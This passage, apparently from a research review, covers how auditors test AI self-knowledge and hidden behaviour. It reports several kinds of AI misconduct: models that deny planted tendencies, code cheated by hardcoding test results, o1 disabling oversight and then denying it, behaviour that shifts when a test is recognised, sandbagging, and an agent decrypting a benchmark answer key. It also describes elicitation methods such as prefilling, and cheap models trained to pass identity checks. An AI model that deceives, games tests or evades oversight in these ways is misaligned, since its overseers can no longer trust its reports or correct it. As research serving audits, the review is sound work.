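| Bad threshold | high | high | a better threshold |
| Verdict missing from the output | near 0.5 | high | internal access only |
| No verdict found | low | low | nothing |

Qwen3-0.6B's poor accuracy on these arguments came mostly from a bad threshold, and internal access added the last 0.08 of AUROC. An auditor with only text could also have fixed most of the problem. Adding four worked examples to the prompt centred the margins on zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised it to 90.2%, which matched the probe. An auditor who tried only the bare question would have wrongly concluded that the model could not judge these arguments at all.

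Larger models needed less repair:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's replies were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the logits avoids that problem.

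A second task came closer to the other two cases. The model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position. The researchers chose the false claims so that the position alone gave no clue to whether a claim was true. Qwen3-0.6B again replied YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so both recovered almost nothing. For two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, the study's clearest sign of a verdict that was mostly missing from the output. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

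One result fits none of the three cases. When "B" meant valid and "A" meant invalid, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. No threshold can fix that, although swapping the two letters would.

The probe's 0.964 is also somewhat inflated, because many of the edited conclusions were implausible in themselves. A probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, a probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model did compute something about whether the conclusion followed. But a probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, scored 0.990 on the same conclusions. The information is about the argument, and finding it in a model's activations is not evidence that the model knows anything about itself.

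### Probes against log-probabilities

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compared probes with log-probabilities on a more practical task. Three open models solved mathematics problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and the harder MATH collection, then judged their own solutions with YES or NO. The researchers took one score from the probability of YES and another from a probe trained on activations at the same point in the text.

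The researchers also computed the score from the top 20 log-probabilities alone, as a user of a commercial interface would have to. AUROC changed by less than 0.0001, because YES or NO was nearly always among them. This table gives the AUROC for telling right solutions from wrong ones:

| Model and problems | Written YES or NO | Probability of YES | Probe | Probe trained on the other collection |
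|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

In every row, replacing the written verdict with its probability helps more than replacing the probability with the probe. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so ranking the solutions by repeated sampling would take many samples.

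The probe was more useful when a human could check only a few answers. Gemma 3 made 80 errors on 1,319 GSM8K problems. A reviewer who checked the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores would catch about 39 of them using the probe and 21 using the probability of YES. The probe found more errors at 5% in all six rows, though for Qwen2.5 on MATH it found only 1.3 percentage points more.

In the last column, a probe trained on one collection and tested on the other did worse than the probability of YES in five of the six rows. The two collections also differed in the numerical precision of the model and the maximum length of its replies, so the new problems may not be the only cause of the worse results.

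Each probe also needed about 7,000 marked solutions, while the probability of YES needed none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would train a classifier on the same labels using log-probabilities and other features of the output.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output, as they do in concept injection. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this approach on Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to test whether the model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or evaluates each answer while writing it and retrieves the result later.

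A model processes each position using only earlier text, so what it computes at the line break straight after the answer cannot depend on the request for a confidence rating that follows. Yet when the researchers added a "high confidence" pattern to the activations at the line break, the model later stated higher confidence, and a "low confidence" pattern lowered it. The patterns had no effect one token after the line break. They worked best at layers 21 to 25 at the line break and at layers 30 to 35 at the colon just before the stated confidence, as one would expect if the evaluation moves from the line break to the colon.

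The activations at the line break might have encoded only the answer. To check, the researchers copied them from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The question and answer in the text stayed the same, but stated confidence fell more than it did in swaps between two high-confidence questions.

These experiments are good evidence that the model stores an evaluation before anyone asks for it. That evaluation is probably not the only source of the model's stated confidence. When the researchers disrupted the model's access to the answer, restoring the line-break activations brought back only part of the original confidence. The main experiments also did not allow written reasoning.

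The stored evaluation predicted differences in stated confidence that token log-probabilities did not. This may be why a model can write "95%" after giving "Canberra" a probability of 78%, though it does not make the 95% accurate. An auditor could have measured the AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence (0.71) from text, but could not have determined whether Gemma was reporting an earlier evaluation or making one on request.

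Similar experiments have traced the decision to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) attached an adjustable gate to each component of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the median model, about 5% of the components mattered to the decision. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining.

Strengthening the abstention components cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised the rate of needless abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models became more cautious without getting better at recognizing what they could answer. A small classifier trained on the outputs of all these components cut needless abstention to 12.7%. Its AUROC was also 8 points higher than that of the model's own preference for answering or abstaining, so its gain did not come only from a better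 threshold.

### What weights add

An auditor could train a probe on activations the developer recorded, but intervening on activations requires control of the model while it runs. With the weights, an auditor can also inspect how the model turns activations into an answer, compare versions from different stages of training, and train the model further.

Villuri and colleagues used the weights to find out why Qwen3-0.6B always replied YES. The model's last matrix has one row for YES and one for NO, and the difference between them is the direction that determines which answer scores higher. That direction separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as well as the probe's did, and in Qwen3-4B the two were equal. Qwen3-0.6B was therefore using roughly the right information but the wrong threshold. The researchers also tested the version from before its training as an assistant, which already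 strongly favoured YES, so the later training had not created the problem.

Further training can test whether a model could learn to express what a probe finds. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems and state calibrated confidence, then tested it on competition problems:

| | Best AUROC from the output | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
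| Before this training | 0.752 | 0.894 |
| After this training | 0.865 | 0.929 |

The gap fell from 0.14 to 0.06. After training, stated confidence was also slightly better calibrated than the probe once its scale was corrected, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. The model may have learned to report information it already had, but the probe's score rose too, so training may also have added information. The result applies to the retrained model, not the original. Auditors have also used activations and weights to look for behaviours that a model was trained to hide.

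### Labels, new topics and larger models

A probe can learn only what its labels define. Each GLM probe learned from 11,835 marked forecasts, but for many self-reports, such as a claim to be interested in a conversation, nobody has comparable labels.

A probe can remain useful on new topics. On news questions from another source, the forecasting probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140, but that was still better than the 0.178 for stated confidence. The failures between GSM8K and MATH were worse, and an auditor cannot tell how well a probe will work on a new topic without grading some answers on that topic.

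Model size is the harder limit to overcome. Most of these experiments used models with no more than 27 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot get the weights of the leading closed models. In the logic test, the probe's lead over the logits shrank from 0.08 with the smallest model to 0.01 with the largest, but the larger models had nearly perfect scores, which left little room for a lead. Testing whether internal access matters less as models improve would require problems that the larger models often get wrong.

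## Can text reveal what a model was trained not to say about itself?

A model that denies a tendency may be unaware of it, or may have been trained to lie about it. With a real model, an auditor usually can't tell which, because nobody has a list of what the model is hiding. Researchers therefore train a known tendency into a model, train the model not to admit it, and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the tendency is. They can then count how often the auditor finds it with chat alone and with other tools.

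### How AuditBench works

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 tendencies, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Half the models learned their tendency from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the tendency. During the audit, every model had a system prompt that identified it as PRISM-4.

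To teach denial, the researchers had an automated attacker extract confessions and another model rewrite them without the admissions. They trained some models only on the rewritten versions. They trained the rest both on the rewritten versions and against the original confessions, and these models confessed least.

The auditor was also a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write system prompts and hold long conversations. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran the audit 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, so each figure here averages 896 runs:

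| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the tendency |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw-text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one call at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

When the agent succeeded using ordinary chat, it rarely needed the model to confess. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond show in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably noticed them. If a model flatters every user and denies doing so, an auditor can learn from text that the tendency exists and that the denial is false, but still hasn't obtained an honest self-report.

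Results also varied widely around the 35.5% average. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it never found one model's scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Repeating the same audit would probably not help much with a model like that.

The scoring was generous too. The agent knew that each of the 56 models had a planted tendency, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Because the benchmark included no models without a planted tendency, it cannot show how often the agent would report one where none existed.

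### More than chat

The three best tools count as black-box because the auditor only writes and reads text, but they require more control over that text than a chat window gives. A chat model reads a conversation as one long document, in which special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first few words of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, or remove the markers and have it continue raw text. A model trained to deny something when it speaks as the assistant may still reveal it in these formats.

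*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) uses the same broad definition of black-box, which includes options beyond standard API access. Providers can withhold those options. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefilled replies, so an outside customer could not use the prefilling tool on them. Anthropic recommends alternatives such as instructions in the system prompt, which the AuditBench agent already had in its ordinary chat.

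It is unclear how much of the improvement came from controlling the format. The same techniques did no better than chat when used one call at a time, and helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returned all the results to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test ordinary chat in batches, so the improvement could come partly from seeing many more replies. An auditor with access to a public API could run that comparison.

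The closest they came was supplying the agent with 50 ready-made conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool. With these, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the animal-welfare tendency in only 37, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and the agent relied on them too heavily to explore on its own.

### Descriptions are easier to find than habits

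Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the tendency into the models. For models trained on documents, raw-text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder denial training and 82.6% after the tougher one. The overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% for models trained on conversations.

This is likely because the documents describe the tendency in words, which a model trained on them can reproduce when it continues raw text. A model can describe itself correctly without introspection, as it can when it calls itself a transformer-based language model.

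Models trained on conversations learned only from examples. Most of them did not reliably confess even before the researchers trained them to make denials, so some of their failures to confess may have come from ignorance rather than concealment.

Text can still expose some tendencies that a model learned from conversations. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditing agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the tendency in all 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this tendency.

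### Tools that look inside

White-box tools helped the agent on some models. For models trained on documents with the milder denial training, its success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across five white-box tools. For models trained on conversations with the same denial training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On the hardest models, which combined conversations with the tougher denial training, extra tools often made the agent perform worse.

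In some cases the tool produced good evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can label, found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another tool, steering towards honesty, adds a pattern to the activations, as in concept injection. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

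The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a larger one might make better use of this evidence. Better tools also change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an improved honesty-steering tool that found the tendency in about 83% to 91% of runs on models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% for an agent without steering. The improved tool is about level with raw-text completion on these easier models, but the comparison did not include models trained on conversations.

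Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make the self-reports more honest. They trained nearly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that made these copies describe their behaviours when asked. Attaching it to the AuditBench models raised the agent's success rate to 59%. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the best earlier black-box tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected faulty training data in some models, repeated their experiments and reported 58.0% for the best black-box tool, so the adapter's lead may be small.

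The adapter seems to bring out information that the models already had, because even a very small version of it worked to some extent. It also produces many false reports. Two models trained to deliberately underperform (sandbag) claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, but comparable models that did not sandbag also claimed it in 15.8% of replies. An auditor would have to test each claim against the model's behaviour, as with any other self-report.

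Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that they had added the behaviour after training the adapter. For two AuditBench behaviours, the adapter reported the behaviour correctly in 22% and 26% of replies when they added it afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when they trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour. Real models are closer to the second case, since nobody has a copy from before their tendencies developed.

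Finding the reason behind a set of behaviours is harder still. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor without the training data found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. Without that tool, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong and sometimes include made-up details of the conversation, so the auditor has to check them.

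### Secrets inside a conversation

Cywiński and colleagues studied models that hide a particular fact rather than a general tendency. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but will not say it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, without revealing its content. A third gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

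A small model then guessed the secret, given the kind of secret to look for, a single exchange, and whatever the tool supplied. For the word and the gender, the scores below are percentages of correct guesses. For the instruction, they measure how close the best of five guesses came, out of 100.

| What the auditor had | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt and reply | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
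| The same, plus the best internal method | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Direct question and reply | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, plus the best internal method | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| The same, plus a prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| The same, plus a user's message completed by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Internal methods did much better than reading the reply when the model was answering ordinary prompts. A model has to use its secret to give a hint or tailor its advice, so the secret is present in its activations at that moment. The same methods gave no comparable benefit on the original, untrained model.

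When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user messages worked clearly better for two of the three secrets. Almost every method failed to reveal the third, a word, probably because the model can refuse to say it without representing it internally. Asking for the word in another language made prefilling more effective.

The researchers used prefilling and user messages only with direct questions, so these results do not show that internal methods beat black-box ones on ordinary prompts. The auditor was also weak, and a stronger model might have guessed "gold" from a hint about Olympic victories and wedding rings.

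The table also makes the internal methods look better by showing only the best one in each case. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features gave the 85.4 for gender, but they lowered the score for the encoded instruction from 23.7 to 19.9. An auditor who did not know the secret would not know which method to trust.

The way researchers build a test model can also favour one kind of tool. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secret then dominated the activations, which made internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the word.

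### Behaviour that needs a trigger

A text-only auditor is much worse off if the behaviour appears only in circumstances the auditor does not think to create. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt said replies went to the user without review. One, for example, then left out warnings about obvious dangers. Each of the five had a matching control model that never showed the misbehaviour.

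The researchers tried five kinds of prefilling and five prompts that gave the model another character to play. The trained models and their controls revealed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates. Anyone who knew the trigger could have exposed the behaviour with a few ordinary prompts. The difficulty is not knowing the trigger, and it also arises with a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

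One solution is to train each model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of its weights, often around 5%. A model that already has the behaviour under some conditions learns it faster than its control does. The auditor must be able to fine-tune the model this way and must guess which behaviour to look for, but doesn't need to know the trigger or get the model to describe itself.

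Kane and colleagues also tried this on AuditBench models built from a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. They dropped models that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough, and tested seven. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the dropped models may be right or nearly right, since there may be little to find.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. After restricted training on examples of this, it reached 64% of the score it got from full training, compared with 0% for lashing out or recommending hard drugs. In a large automated search for prompts, other researchers had already found the false claims about code but no sign of the other two behaviours.

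## Does the audited model behave like the model people use?

A text-only audit measures one endpoint over a few days, and its result may not hold for the people who rely on it. They may be getting a different model, the provider may have updated the model since the audit, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently.

### Which model is answering

Some people reach a model through a reseller because the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country. A reseller can charge for a flagship model but secretly send the requests to a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial services through the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official interface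 and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Anyone who measured calibration through these resellers would have attributed an unknown model's results to Gemini.

Such checks look for a fingerprint, a pattern of replies that distinguishes one model from others. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds one from facts at the edge of what a model can recall, using questions that the model answers consistently and other models often answer differently. Models usually give the same answers about common facts, and a model contradicts itself too often about very obscure ones. In tests on four models, each repeated its own answers to the chosen questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the others matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time. The answers don't have to be right, so GPT-5.4's answer that hexamethyldisilazane boils at 126°C would be just as useful if it were wrong.

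The auditor first asks the official endpoint to propose obscure numerical facts, and keeps the questions whose answers stay the same under different settings. The auditor then asks the official endpoint these questions again to measure how often its answers differ from the stored ones, and does the same with the reseller.

Some disagreement is innocent, so the method allows for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted about 3 of its 224 stored answers. Its true rate could be higher, so KBF uses the 99% upper confidence bound, $p_0$, which here is about 4.4%. If the reseller's answers disagree $k$ times out of $n$, KBF computes

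$$P(X \ge k), \quad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

and flags the endpoint if this probability is below 5%. With 224 answers, that takes about 16 disagreements, or 7%.

Across 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions of a model from the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 controls or in 28 later ones, which included GPT-6 Astra. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready. With only 44 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, which is a lot when a flag could lead to an accusation of fraud. Fang and colleagues sensibly call KBF a triage tool. Across eleven resellers, it flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of which were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

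An endpoint can pass without being identical to the original. KBF flagged none of nine endpoints that served compressed versions of a model, with weights stored at lower precision. If a reseller swaps the model for only some requests, two rounds of questions catch it 95% of the time only once the swapped share reaches 15% to 55%, depending on the models. Fingerprints also go out of date. After 179 days, GLM-5's answers differed from its stored ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%.

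### Training a cheap model to pass

A dishonest reseller could also train the cheap model to imitate the expensive one. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) did this with three small models, each imitating a larger model from the same family. On a check that uses a fixed set of questions such as "Which model is this?", the imitators passed 76% to 95% of the time, nearly as often as the genuine models. On a check that compares the distribution of ordinary replies, they passed 23% to 60% of the time, compared with 7% to 43% before this training. Imitators of a model from another family almost always failed the first check.

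The researchers did not try the attack on KBF, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters. Learning to imitate another model also did not make the imitators more capable. One solved 9% of a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 50% for the model it was imitating, so an ordinary ability test would have exposed it. The attack depends on knowing what kind of questions the auditor will ask, so auditors have good reason to keep their questions private and replace them often. But a reseller that recognizes the questions can forward them to the genuine model.

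Buying access directly from the developer avoids most of this, but it doesn't establish which configuration the auditor is testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights and different safeguards. It also reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai, the company's chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Hidden instructions could affect self-reports too. Mythos 5.1 follows system prompts to assert something false more often than recent Claude models do, if it judges the harm to be low. A company might therefore get it to deny a weakness by changing only the system prompt.

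An auditor can't prove what produced a reply without the provider's cooperation. The provider could supply a signed attestation, in which trusted hardware certifies the software and weights that produced the reply. It could also supply a cryptographic proof, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attestation would be much more useful if it also covered the hidden instructions and filters. Without an attestation, the auditor should report the seller, the exact model and configuration, any instructions the auditor added, and whether the provider disclosed its own instructions. An auditor who ran a fingerprint check should also report the result and the date of the reference answers.

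### Updates nobody announces

Providers offer fixed versions of their models, but customers have no practical way to verify that a version stays the same. Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. xAI, its developer, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

On the minority of endpoints that return log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues can detect changes very cheaply. They send the letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. After several repeats on each of two dates, they average each token's log-probability and compute the mean difference over the $n$ tokens:

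$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{before}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

Log-probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so $S$ is never exactly zero. To judge whether $S$ is too large to be explained by these fluctuations, the researchers pool the replies from both dates, split them at random into two groups and recompute $S$, repeating this many times. If the original value is larger than nearly all the recomputed ones, something has changed.

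This method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation in open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that read only text. Over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 189 real endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. They used a strict threshold for this count, so they probably missed smaller updates. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.

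With text alone, an auditor can look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) finds them by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those whose replies differ. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one logit by 0.05. At temperature 1, the split moves from 50–50 to about 51–49, which is hard to notice. At temperature 0.01, it moves to more than 99–1.

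Five such prompts, sampled three times each, distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.9. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at the same prices. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The trial covered only cheap endpoints, and the method failed on two that hid the model's reasoning and with it the first token. Many leading closed models also hide these.

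Neither method shows what changed or whether the change affected the model's self-knowledge. An alarm is a reason to repeat part of the audit. Running the check at the start and end of the audit also makes sense, because if the model is updated partway through, the auditor could collect self-reports from one version and behaviour from another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing again after significant updates and after new features such as web search are added.

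The provider can help by keeping the audited version available and announcing changes to hidden instructions as well as to weights. The audit report should list the dates of the first and last prompts, the results of any checks for changes, and the kinds of changes that would make its findings out of date.

### Noticing the test

Test recognition is harder to deal with, because an auditor with the right model and version may still see unusual behaviour. Current estimates of how often models notice tests come from quite different methods. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's figures for two Claude models. *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives figures from the evaluator Apollo Research for GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation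 awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes the Mythos figures from Anthropic's own report.

| What the evaluators counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifies the test when asked afterwards | Claude Opus 4.5: 12.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.5% |
| Model mentions a test unprompted | Claude Opus 4.5: 11.0% | Claude Opus 4.6: 2.3% |
| Model voices suspicion of a test | GPT-6 Astra's predecessor: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
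| Internal readouts link recognition to a choice the model made | Claude Mythos 5.1: 35% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% |

An auditor who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that Opus 4.6 noticed fewer tests than Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 was much better at identifying them. But asking the model afterwards may create a suspicion that it did not have during the task.

Recognition rates also depend on the test. According to 新智元, a DeepSeek model showed signs of recognition in 77% to 95% of cases when the safety conflict was obvious, and in 25% to 67% when the task looked like ordinary engineering or research. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely voiced recognition on its tasks.

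There is less evidence on whether recognition changes what models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But a self-report from Fable 5.2 that it cheats about 7% of the time would have looked accurate with the extra line and badly wrong without it.

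In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect purposes moved the results in opposite directions. So an auditor who adds "this is a test" and sees no change can't rule out that knowing about the test affects the model's behavior, because the model may be responding to what it thinks the test is for.

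Self-reports are especially vulnerable to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. An auditor can disguise a coding task as ordinary work, but a user would be unlikely to ask "How often do you cheat?" A model may therefore suspect a test when it describes itself but not when it works for users. Calibration questions are also easy to recognize as tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test. With no system prompt, the symbol appeared in 91% of answers to questions from the MMLU exam and 8% of replies to real users' prompts. Recognizing a test does not necessarily change how sure a model says it is, but an auditor can check by rewording the same questions as a user might ask them.

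A model that recognizes a test can also find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The model would be right to be highly confident in those answers, but an auditor would learn little from that confidence about how well the model judges its own research.

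### Failing on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, undermines the comparison of a model's forecasts with its results, because the model controls both and the results are no longer independent of the forecasts. If the model predicts failure and then fails on purpose, the two agree and the model appears to know its limits.

Sandbagging seems to be rare so far, although the evidence is limited. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging. It also calls the model one of the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks, so the model may be harder to monitor. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, which a text-only auditor often cannot see.

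An auditor using only text can give the model the same tasks with different apparent stakes. For example, one version could suggest that a high score will lead to restrictions, and another that it will lead to wider use. A large difference in success between versions would be good evidence of sandbagging. No difference would be much weaker evidence against it, since the model might recognize that the stakes in both versions are invented.

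The provider could give auditors the model's full reasoning and figures on how it behaves in real use, like those Hsu and Arnesen had. Apollo Research (2026) also wants evaluators to have white-box access, but that may not be enough yet. Donnelly and colleagues used their § symbol to test three kinds of detector that read a model's activations, and none reliably identified when the model had recognized a test. The symbol is an imperfect label because it rarely appeared on tests with harmful requests, some of which the original model had recognized as tests. Auditors should therefore report how they measured test recognition and whether they could see the model's reasoning, and give separate results for the test-like and ordinary versions of each task.

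## How much access do auditors get, and how much should they have?

Only the provider can give an auditor the model's full reasoning, a version of the model that doesn't change, or figures from real use. Auditors and companies disagree about how much of this access outsiders should have. Most of their arguments concern dangerous capabilities or a company's safety practices, so only some bear on whether a model describes itself accurately.

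### Is text enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are insufficient, and compare them to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on guesses about which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently using gradients, which measure how slight changes to the input or the weights would affect the output.

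The limits of text-only testing matter most when a single failure would be serious. A thousand harmless replies do not prove that a model would never help someone build a weapon. Calibration is easier to test because it is an average. A few hundred suitable questions are enough to estimate whether answers given at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, even though they are a tiny fraction of what anyone could ask. The developer could still train the model on the test questions, but the auditor can write new ones.

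The argument does apply to absolute denials. If a model says it never misleads users, a single rare trigger that causes it to mislead them makes the statement false, and an auditor who sees only text may never find that trigger.

Limited access also makes it hard for auditors to check a model's reasons. OpenAI's o1 system card describes a test in which the model disabled its oversight mechanism, then denied it in a follow-up interview. Apollo Research, which designed the test, could catch the denial because it had a record of what o1 had done. But it could not see o1's reasoning, so it had to rely on another self-report to explain the denial, a summary from the model that OpenAI warned might not be faithful.

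In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum an auditor should get. They argue that it balances the auditor's needs against trade secrets and privacy, and helps make audits standard and efficient. Standardization is useful for testing self-knowledge because auditors can put the same questions to models from rival companies and compare the scores, whereas they would have to train a separate probe for each model. Anyone with an account can also repeat the test, provided the model is still available.

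Casper and colleagues accept that minimum but object to audits that stop there. They want auditors to disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the results.

### Why companies hold back

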